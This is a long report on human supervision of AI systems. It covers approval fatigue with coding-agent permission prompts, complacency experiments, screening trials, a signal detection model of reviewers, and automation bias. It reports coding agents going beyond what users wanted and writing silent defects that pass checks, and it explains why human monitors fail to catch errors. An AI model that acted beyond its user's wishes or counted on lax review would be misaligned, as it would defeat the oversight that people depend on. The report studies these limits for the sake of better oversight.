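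*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Other software agents did much of the remaining reviewing, and people took part in the recorded review of only about 16% of all the requests. The share that people checked is probably higher, since maintainers can read code without leaving a comment. Even so, the finding of extra review rounds may apply only to the minority of AI-written changes that a person examined. A project can put more effort into each review but less into reviewing overall because it reviews fewer changes, which can let defects through.

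### Approving an agent's commands

Supervision can also consist of many small decisions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about a feature launched in March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August.

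The engineering post describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. A developer may face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, often in the middle of other work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that, for each prompt, a conscientious user has to judge the step as an expert would, foresee unintended results, and remember the agent's plan and what it has already done. Nearly every command is harmless, so this effort almost never changes the answer. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had either used a mode that skips the prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly.

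A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped checking. If ten of every 1,000 commands are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 990, a rate of 99%. Someone who rejected 30 commands at random would have a lower approval rate, 97%, the same as Claude Code's users, but would stop an average of only 0.3 of the ten dangerous commands.

A better test is to plant a known error and see who notices. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

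This is much stronger evidence of approval fatigue than the 97%. However, the testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had nothing of their own to lose, so a developer working on a live database might do better. Part of the decline may also come from which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who approve without reading get through more of them.

Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. In auto mode, a classifier rather than the user judges the commands, and it blocked 89% of the same dangerous ones. Anthropic was more cautious in the earlier engineering post. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

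When the agent shows the same users a plan for the whole task, they reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. People reject plans for many reasons, including taste, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors they catch, but it does suggest that they are reading the plans. Plans come up less often than permission prompts, and users can compare them with what they wanted done.

### The older problem of alarms

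Hospitals had a similar problem long before coding agents existed. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026), a paper on cyber-defence aboard submarines, collects figures from several fields. In clinical settings, between 85% and 99.4% of alarms are invalid. Intensive-care nurses may face 350 alarms per bed per day, about one every four minutes. This volume of false alarms measurably slows the response to real events. Computer security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and cannot act on 67% of them.

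People in these jobs learn which alerts rarely matter and stop responding to them. This is reasonable given what they have seen, but they can then miss a rare real alarm of a type they have learned to ignore. Repeated alerts make this worse. On the submarine that Conklin and colleagues describe, some alerts need repairs that the crew cannot make at sea, and others result from how the system was installed and never clear. The sailor on watch sees them all in the same list as alerts about real intrusions.

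In both alarm fatigue and approval fatigue, one response is right nearly every time, and the person gives it before looking. But a nurse who ignores a real alarm leaves a patient's existing problem untreated, while a developer who approves a bad command lets the agent create a new problem.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In European breast screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each woman's scans, and screening finds a cancer in only about five or six women per 1,000. The Swedish Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether an AI system could decide which scans need the second radiologist.

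The trial, reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the usual double reading. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each examination in the top risk category, which held 7.2% of examinations, and one radiologist read each of the rest. The radiologists could see the score and, except on low-risk examinations, could turn on marks showing suspicious areas. They were told to turn on the marks only at the end of their own reading.

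Radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group than in the group without AI (61,248 versus 109,692). They found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. The number of false alarms hardly differed (772 with AI and 765 without), nor did the number of difficult cases that went to a joint meeting, so the work had not simply moved elsewhere.

To check that fewer readings did not lead to more missed cancers, the trial mainly compared rates of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The statistical range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more interval cancers with AI. This meets the trial's condition that the rate be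 no more than 20% higher with AI, but it does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

Screening with AI detected 80.5% of all the cancers found at screening or afterwards, compared with 73.8% for double reading. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer afterwards, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been found within two years otherwise. Many were small invasive cancers, for which early treatment may help, but a few may never have caused harm.

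### Why sorting scans saves work

The Swedish arrangement in MASAI saves work by removing whole readings. For every 1,000 women, double reading takes 2,000 readings, while one reading for each woman and a second for 7.2% of them takes 1,072. An AI that comments on every case saves no work if a person still has to read each case in full. In an older experiment cited in *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on AI in breast imaging, radiologists had AI support on every scan. They became slightly more accurate, but their average reading time was almost the same, at 146 seconds without the AI and 149 seconds with it.

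A radiologist still looked at every scan, and the radiologists did not automatically follow the AI. They were instructed to call back every woman the AI placed in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they called back only 38.9% of these women.

The 44% reduction is in the number of readings, not the time spent, and nobody in the trial measured mental effort. The readings saved were second readings of lower-risk scans, which probably take less time. A German study of another AI system, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), found that radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans the AI had tagged as normal, and 99 seconds when it raised an alert about a scan they had been ready to call normal.

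If Sweden's lower-risk and high-risk scans took those times to read, the arrangement would still save about a third of the reading time, instead of almost half. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since most high-risk scans would not take 99 seconds. The German timings alone cannot show a saving, because the researchers could not time radiologists working without AI, and the scans tagged as normal may have been easier to read.

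Eisemann and colleagues also considered leaving the scans tagged as normal unread. The AI group had 154,891 of these, and radiologists found 20 cancers among them. At an average of 39 seconds each, reading them all once takes about 1,680 hours, or 84 hours for each cancer found. The researchers calculated that a programme that skipped these scans would still have found more cancers than ordinary double reading. These figures can help the health service decide whether 84 hours of a radiologist's time is too much for one cancer.

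### When supervision saves work

An organisation can make a saving like Sweden's only if it already does some work it can drop. Sweden's screening programme had two people reading every scan, so it could cut second readings. A welfare office where one official handles each file has no second reading to cut.

Saving work also requires a reliable way to choose which checks to drop. The Swedish researchers used the AI's risk score in screening about 53,000 women, compared them with a similar number screened without it, and waited two years to count the cancers each method had missed. Few employers have similarly tested the signs their staff use to decide which AI output to read closely. Many would also struggle to find out later which decisions were wrong, whereas a missed cancer usually becomes apparent in time.

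The work of supervision also depends on how much there is to check. A screening programme invites a fixed number of women, so faster reading does not add to the checking. Office workers and developers can use the time they save to produce more, which someone then has to review. Anthropic reports that, among business customers, developers who use Claude Code's auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. They chose to adopt the feature, so they may have been more productive anyway. But if auto mode causes even part of the increase, some of the checking that developers no longer do command by command has become extra work for whoever reviews the finished code.

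## How reliable systems weaken attention and skill

In Anthropic's test with planted commands, people refused fewer of the dangerous ones the longer a session went on. A likely reason is that each harmless command made the next one seem less worth reading. When a system is usually right, a supervisor's attention can drift within an hour, and over months the supervisor may also become less able to recognise errors.

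### Why success reduces checking

Suppose a supervisor starts out regarding every error rate for a new system as equally likely. After *n* suggestions in a row without an error, the estimated chance that the next one is wrong is 1 / (*n* + 2), a result called Laplace's rule of succession. The estimate is about 8% after 10 suggestions, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. A full check still takes as long as it did on the first day, but after 1,000 suggestions without an error, the supervisor expects only about one check in a thousand to find one.

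This reasoning works only for someone who would have noticed the errors. A merit worker who no longer opens pay slips stops finding mismatches, so a renewal with a silent error looks like another success. The worker's estimate of the error rate keeps falling, whatever the true rate is.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI. One examined the system's work at first, then concluded that it was doing a good job and left it to do the task. Others checked less when they were in a hurry or when little was at stake. Some chose to check less, but several did not notice they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong. One said it "snapped me out of it" when an AI cited an article that did not exist.

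One interviewee scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked, but people at work more often turn from the system to another task. Parasuraman and Manzey based their 2010 account of complacency on this competition for attention. Because the system seldom fails, neglecting it usually has no bad result, which strengthens the habit of neglecting it.

People also automate tasks largely to free their attention for other things. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 people do three simulated flight tasks at once. When software took over one task, people generally did better at the others, although the gain shrank with practice. But they often failed to report the software's occasional slight malfunctions. People with automated tracking reported only half of them, and those with automated fuel management reported a quarter.

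### The complacency experiments

The best-known evidence of complacency comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). In two experiments, 40 people flew a simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft's systems. The software missed some malfunctions, which participants had to catch.

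The 1992 report describes a version with 24 people in more detail. Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one of four gauges drifted from the middle. Normally the software lit a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the software failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. After that the software corrected the fault anyway, so a person who was looking elsewhere might never learn about it.

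One group used software with constant reliability. For half of this group, it caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, and for the other half it caught nine. A second group used software that alternated between these two levels from block to block. The researchers told everyone that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch what it missed, but also to focus on tracking and fuel.

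The groups had been equally good at spotting faults when they watched the gauges without help. With the software on, the alternating group was soon catching more than 80% of the faults the software missed, while the constant group's rate stayed low. In the 1993 paper, the gap was substantial after about 20 minutes. At the end of the 1992 experiment, the researchers switched the software off for 20 minutes to imitate a total breakdown. The constant group then improved, but still did worse than the alternating group.

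The 1993 paper also reports that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the software's reliability varied. They were evidently able to spot the failures, but missed them when other work competed for their attention. A benefits official with a queue of files and a ringing telephone is closer to the people with three tasks than to those with one.

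In the 1992 experiment, however, people whose software missed seven faults in 16 were no more watchful than people whose software missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues found this somewhat surprising. They had correctly predicted that unchanging reliability would make people more complacent than varying reliability, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that a person forms a fixed view of a device on first meeting it and that each later encounter of the same kind confirms the view. But they had divided only 24 people among four patterns of reliability, so they could easily have missed a real effect of the level of reliability. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which introduces a questionnaire on the subject, cites several studies in which people grew more complacent as systems became more reliable. In one that varied reliability, people caught more failures when the system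 failed more often, though never as many as when they did the task by hand.

The other awkward result is that the watchful group did just as well at tracking and fuel management as the complacent group. If people divide a fixed amount of attention among tasks, closer monitoring should have made the watchful group worse at the other two. Perhaps the complacent group made little use of the attention it saved. Or the scores may have been too crude to show a small difference, since fuel management varied greatly from person to person in the companion experiment.

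Software that misses one fault in eight is also much less reliable than most systems an employer would buy. Parasuraman and colleagues thought that even with software that was at least 99% reliable, complacency could still limit people's performance after a total breakdown, but they did not test this. People can become complacent even if they are experts or know that the software can fail. The participants in these experiments had heard that it was imperfect, and *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that researchers have observed complacency in experts as well as novices.

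### Long watches and rare errors

Supervisors can miss errors without being complacent. One cause is the vigilance decrement, in which people watching for infrequent, unpredictable signals detect fewer of them the longer they watch. It can occur without automation. A guard who trusts nobody and does nothing but watch a row of screens for two hours will probably miss more at the end than at the start. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of how pilots and other operators lose touch with automated systems, treats this decline separately from complacency towards highly reliable systems. It also cites studies in which people could not sustain attention efficiently for hours.

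Both groups in the 1992 study worked for the same two hours, and detection in the alternating group rose early and stayed high, so time on watch does not explain the flight experiments. The difference between fatigue and complacency also matters in practice, because a rest should help a tired supervisor, but a complacent one may return with no more reason to look than before.

When nearly all suggestions are correct, most signs of trouble are false alarms, so even a fresh and careful reviewer needs stronger evidence before acting on one. The rarity of errors does not explain the flight experiments either, because both groups had an average of 4.5 faults to catch per block. In the constant-reliability group, some people had two faults in every block and others had seven, while everyone in the alternating group had two in one block and seven in the next.

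In real work, the causes usually occur together. The review mentions that operators of systems that fail once in every 10 million hours of use tend to underestimate the possibility of an error. Someone would have to watch such a system day and night for more than 1,100 years to expect to see one failure, so these operators cannot learn from their own experience that failures happen.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

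A supervisor who steps in more often catches more errors but also reverses more suggestions that were right. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose analysing this trade-off with signal detection theory, a framework for decisions based on imperfect evidence. The theory separates a person's sensitivity (how well they can tell wrong outputs from right ones) from their response bias (how readily they report an error on given evidence).

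The hit rate is the share of wrong suggestions on which a reviewer intervenes, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for correct suggestions. Both depend on the reviewer's threshold, which is how much doubt they need before they intervene. A reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate but also rejects every correct suggestion, so the hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

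Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no suggestions, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 12 of the wrong ones (60%) but also wrongly reverses 49 of the 980 correct ones (5%). The review raises the number of errors from 20 to 57 and lowers accuracy from 98% to 94.3%. A manager may still think the reviewer is valuable, because the 12 corrections are visible and nobody has a list of the 49 new errors.

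In general, let *e* be the share of suggestions that are wrong, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *H* > (1 − *e*) × *F*.

The left side is the errors removed and the right side is the errors added, both as a share of all suggestions. The reviewer must therefore be right in more than half of all interventions. In the example, the reviewer is right in 12 out of 61. To meet the condition with the same hit rate, the reviewer would have to intervene on fewer than 12 of the 980 correct suggestions, a false-alarm rate below about 1.2%.

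The same reviewer would be useful with a worse system. If 100 of the 1,000 suggestions were wrong, the reviewer would correct 60 and wrongly reverse 45, and errors would fall from 100 to 85. The reviewer breaks even when the system is wrong about 7.7% of the time. An organisation could therefore find that its reviewers help when it installs a system, yet be worse off with them after three upgrades, even though the reviewers have not changed.

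The condition treats all errors as equally bad. If leaving a wrong suggestion in place does ten times the harm of reversing a correct one, the original 20 errors do 200 units of harm. After review, 8 wrong suggestions remain and 49 correct ones have been reversed, which together do 129 units of harm, so the review is worthwhile after all. The condition also assumes that rejecting a wrong suggestion produces the right answer. That is true of a yes-or-no question, but where many answers are possible, only the errors that the reviewer then corrects count as removed.

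The In-Mind article cites research in which human oversight made accurate or fair outputs worse. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, therefore set out three levels of ambition for oversight, each harder to achieve than the last. At the first, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. At the second, the person detects errors and decides whether to override the system. At the third, which they call "synergy", the person corrects errors while leaving good outputs alone, so that the person and the AI together do better than either would separately.

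### Raising the threshold or improving the evidence

The reviewer in the example could intervene less. In the usual mathematical model, every suggestion gives the reviewer some degree of doubt, and the reviewer intervenes when that doubt passes a threshold. Wrong suggestions cause more doubt on average, but the doubt varies, following overlapping bell curves of equal width for right and wrong suggestions. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. A reviewer with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5% has a sensitivity of about 1.9. The table shows the results for the same 1,000 suggestions at other thresholds, and with a reviewer who has higher sensitivity.

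| Sensitivity and threshold | Wrong suggestions corrected (of 20) | Correct suggestions reversed (of 980) | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9, threshold as in the example | 12 | 49 | 57 |
| 1.9, higher threshold | 6.7 | 9.8 | 23.1 |
| 1.9, best possible threshold | 2.7 | 1.3 | 18.6 |
| 3.0, best possible threshold | 11.6 | 2.5 | 10.9 |

If 20 of 1,000 suggestions are wrong, a reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.9 who wants to minimize the total of missed errors and needless interventions should step in only about four times, and will miss 17 of the 20 errors. The reviewer misses so many because errors are rare, though it looks like negligence. If half of the suggestions were wrong, the same reviewer's best threshold would catch about 83% of the errors.

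At best, this reviewer removes fewer than two errors on balance, while a reviewer with a sensitivity of 3.0 removes about nine. An instruction to be more suspicious lowers the threshold, which makes the results worse in this example. Opening the pay slip raises sensitivity because it gives the reviewer information that distinguishes wrong suggestions from right ones. Complacency reduces sensitivity because a supervisor who has stopped opening documents has less of this information, and no threshold can make up for that.

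The model is harder to apply where people disagree about what an error is. Langer and colleagues extend it to unfair outputs and point out that somebody must first choose a standard of fairness. Two equally attentive reviewers may have very different measured hit rates because one regards an unequal rejection rate as unfair and the other does not.

### How 36 programmers missed hidden defects

After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment that shows where human checking fails. They asked 36 people to write six short Python functions with a coding agent that edited the file directly. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an obvious fault that made automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect: it broke one of the requirements but passed the checks.

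The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples, ask the agent questions and reopen the list of requirements. The researchers varied the order of the conditions from person to person, and after three tasks they showed everyone how their first solutions had done.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome, or 39%. The share varied widely by task. One function was supposed to calculate what each club member owed, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A single well-chosen example exposes this defect, because a charge followed by an equal refund should give a balance of zero, and nine of 12 people resolved it. Another function was supposed to merge overlapping room bookings, but the agent's code also merged classes that ran back to back, and only one of 12 people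 resolved that defect.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory checks. In 23 cases the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases participants looked into risks specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of these 35 cases and missed it in the other five. They fixed it in 26 cases, and resolved two more defects by other routes.

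An employer who logged activity would have seen what looked like diligent supervision nearly every time. Participants' heart rate and eye movements, measured by wearable sensors, also did not reliably distinguish the defects they resolved from the ones they missed.

The participants did not know which defects they had missed. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect, and seeing their earlier results barely changed it. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for missed ones. These ratings were mainly useful for comparing different checks by the same person, since people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than others.

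Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference must be time spent repairing the code, so five more minutes of looking would not necessarily have revealed the other defects. Those who succeeded also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62%, against 43%), which fits with reading and thinking, though daydreaming would look the same in a log.

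Complacency does not fully explain these results. Four of the six tasks contained a fault, so errors were not rare, and nobody used the agent long enough to see a long record of success. Much of the difficulty was knowing what to test. Supervisors at work face rarer errors and have had longer to get used to the system, which should make them miss more errors. But they usually have more at stake, and one participant said that the tasks felt unimportant and that serious work would get more checking.

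Participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second. They checked about as often in both halves, but in the second, more of their checks were relevant to the task and they interpreted the results better. Learning that they had missed something may have taught them where to look, although practice on three tasks could have had the same effect.

### Does a visible failure restore attention?

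Several participants said that an obvious mistake by the agent made them suspicious of its next answer, and Dissanayake and colleagues could test this using the order of the tasks. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when the agent completed one task correctly in between. A single success may have been enough to remove their suspicion.

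The comparison is fragile because the 11 cases came from only six people, and two more successes among those cases would have raised the rate from 9% to 27%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call the result suggestive.

The 9% is also oddly low. Participants resolved about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If a failure makes people alert and the alertness then fades, detection should return to about that level. A correct answer may reassure people more after a failure than at other times, but chance seems at least as likely an explanation. Overall, participants resolved about the same share of defects before a visible failure as after one.

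Experiments with more people could settle how long alertness lasts after someone comes across an error. If it lasts for only one case, a supervisor who comes across an error once a month is on guard for a few minutes a month.

### What disuse does to skill

In this experiment, beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Supervising a coding agent seems to depend more on programming skill than on familiarity with agents, which is a problem if people who use agents get less practice at programming.

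Bainbridge raised this worry about plant operators in 1983, and Mitchell and colleagues apply it to AI agents. People who decide cases themselves have to look for evidence, weigh explanations and find out which of their judgements were mistaken, and they do these things less often when they approve suggestions instead. Mitchell and colleagues are most concerned about newcomers, who may never acquire the knowledge they need to step in. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, and much of the evidence it cites concerns critical thinking in general rather than skill at a particular job. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that their own coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now generated everything.

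Skill loss is different from losing track of the current case. A developer who has let an agent work alone for an hour may not know what it has changed, but can find out by reading. Mitchell and colleagues discuss this in terms of situation awareness, meaning a grasp of what is happening at the moment. Skill loss develops more slowly and is harder to fix, because a person who has all the facts may no longer know how to interpret them.

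### The colonoscopy study

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors working without AI after getting used to it. They compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI came into routine use with those from the three months after. In total, 19 experienced doctors carried out 1,443 of these examinations at four Polish centres.

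The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the second period. The 95% confidence interval for the drop of 6.0 percentage points runs from about 1.5 to 10.5, so the data are compatible with anything from a small decline to a very large one. The link with AI exposure remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

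Budzyń and colleagues used existing records and did not assign doctors or patients at random. According to the review, the rate may have been falling anyway, the patients may have differed, or the season may have played a part. Differences between patients are a particular worry because, once a centre has an AI system, somebody decides which patients to examine without it, and those patients may be less likely to have adenomas. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a 2026 commentary, also advises caution about the finding.

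Even if the AI did cause the decline, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than "deskilled". Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may have got used to waiting for the system to point something out, and so searched the screen less actively when it was off. That habit would be closer to complacency than to lost knowledge, and it might go away after a few weeks of unaided work. Either problem would lower the detection rate, so the rate alone can't show which one occurred.

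The review found no other direct evidence that clinicians perform worse without AI after using it. A prospective study, in which researchers decide what to compare before they have the results, is better suited to this question than old records are. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) prospectively studied doctors with different levels of experience, looking for gains as well as losses in skill.

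Training with AI may help beginners build skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared doctors who had trained with AI detection with others who had trained conventionally, and concluded that the AI improved the quality of trainees' later examinations. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could account for the result. It is still plausible that a system that points out adenomas helps beginners learn what to look for but leads experts to look less hard.

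A decline in unaided skill also has to be weighed against what the AI adds. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review, randomised trials have consistently found higher detection rates with AI, particularly for very small growths, though it is unclear whether finding more of these saves lives. A patient whose doctor uses the AI may therefore be better off even if the doctor has become somewhat worse without it. The loss of skill matters when the AI is unavailable or misses something the doctor would once have seen.

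Supervision depends on those cases. In the table of reviewers above, a fall in sensitivity from 3.0 to 1.9 leaves about 19 of the system's 20 errors uncaught after review, up from about 11. The reviewer would still approve nearly everything. Budzyń and colleagues could measure a decline only because the Polish centres kept doing some examinations without AI. A hospital that used AI for every patient would have no unaided examinations for comparison.

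## How people respond to wrong suggestions

Even attentive supervisors who have kept their skills can make mistakes, because seeing a suggestion changes the judgement they are supposed to test it with. In experiments, wrong suggestions have led radiologists, physicians and teachers to make errors even when the material in front of them showed the right answer. Professionals also make the opposite error of disregarding good advice.

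### What a visible suggestion does to a judgement

Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a figure the person has already seen. A weighted average is a simple way to describe it. Suppose a teacher would give a piece of work 8 out of 10 unaided, but sees a suggested mark of 5 and gives it a weight *w* of 0.4. The final mark is

(1 − *w*) × 8 + *w* × 5 = 6.8.

If the adviser is as accurate as the teacher and their errors are independent, averaging their judgments is usually the best policy. But the teacher makes a mistake by giving a suggestion the same weight when the available evidence shows it is wrong. A teacher who always gives suggestions a weight of 0.4 adopts 40% of every error, however large.

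A suggestion also affects what people look at. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which an AI wrongly cleared some mammograms that showed cancer. The median share of cancers that readers caught fell from 71% to 39%. Gaze measurements showed that they looked at these scans less often and for less time, so they gathered less of the evidence that would have contradicted the AI.

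Acting on a wrong suggestion can also keep people from seeing evidence against it. In two experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 223 physicians decided whether to give a drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as having high sensitivity to the drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels meant nothing. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians learned each patient's outcome straight after each decision.

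The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. A typical physician therefore saw about three highly sensitive patients go untreated, too few to learn how such patients do without the drug. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at about 70 out of 100 for the highly sensitive patients and 51 for the others, although the right answer for both was 50.

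In the second experiment the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still rated it at 68 for one group and 47 for the other. These ratings partly reflect a general illusion, since people tend to credit a treatment when most patients get better anyway. The false label accounts for the roughly 20-point difference between the groups.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that doctors who knew nothing else about the disease may have been reasonable to defer to the label. They add that most physicians learn to follow tested protocols and to depart from them only for a strong reason.

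That habit means supervisors need stronger evidence to reject a suggestion than to accept it. A supervisor working without a suggestion picks whichever answer seems more likely, but one who is given a suggestion may override it only when they are, say, 80% sure it is wrong. If they are 70% sure, they accept it, and seven times out of ten they accept an error. The higher standard makes sense if the 70% reflects only their own reading of the case, but it does harm if they have already taken the AI's good record into account.

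### Radiologists and physicians with wrong advice

In a 2023 study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 45%.

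Experience evidently helped, but even the most experienced readers misjudged most of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers did not compare these results with the same radiologists' readings without AI, so the radiologists might have misjudged some of these scans anyway.

A stronger design gives two groups the same cases but puts errors in only one group's advice. Qazi and colleagues did this in a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course that covered evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted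 errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

Three assessors, who did not know which group a physician was in, scored the quality of the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

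These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the flawed group's six cases came with correct recommendations. If the errors affected only the other three cases, the reasoning score in those cases would be about 28 points lower. On the same assumption, the physicians still put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice, so they did not follow it blindly.

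The trial shows that doctors did worse with wrong advice than with right advice. It had no group without AI, so it does not show that doctors do worse with an AI that is wrong half the time than with no AI. It also had no group without the course, so the training may have reduced the damage without preventing it.

### A heart-sound system that stopped working

Supervisors are also supposed to notice when a system that used to work breaks down. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 participants in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a trial published in npj Digital Medicine. They call the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal.

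The participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had chosen its suggestions themselves. It was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In total it was right about 20 of the 40, no better than chance.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. Each case had only two possible answers and the AI always suggested the wrong one, so participants' final answers in the last block agreed with the AI in 42% of cases. They would have got some of those wrong on their own.

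Half of the participants worked judgement first, meaning that they gave an answer and a confidence rating before seeing the suggestion and could then change both. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that this would help people catch wrong suggestions. In the last block, the judgement-first group got 52% right (125 correct answers from 24 people), while the group that saw the suggestion first got 65% right (155 from 24 people). The gap may be partly due to chance, but the trial gives no sign that judgement first helped.

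The judgement-first group's first answers also show how accurate participants were unaided. This accuracy did not fall significantly over the session, even in the last block, where the researchers had paired each sound with the picture of a different recording as an extra clue that something was badly wrong. The recordings had apparently not become much harder. In many cases, participants had the right answer and gave it up after seeing the AI's.

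After the session, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

The confidence ratings suggest why so few participants noticed. People in the judgement-first group became less confident in their unaided answers, although those answers were about as good as before. The paper describes no feedback on which answers were correct, so participants who kept disagreeing with the AI had to decide which of them was wrong. Many seem to have doubted themselves, though Schlicker and colleagues offer this explanation only tentatively.

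The breakdown was also faster and more complete than most real ones would be, and a doctor with a patient in the room would have more information than a recording provides. However, the participants had no other patients waiting.

A different study found that the order does matter. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, reports that physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its view before forming their own, especially when a language model's explanation came first. The heart-sound AI gave only a one-word verdict, which is less persuasive than a written argument, and that may explain part of the difference between the studies. Recording a view first also protects only people who are willing to keep it when the AI disagrees.

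### Harder decisions

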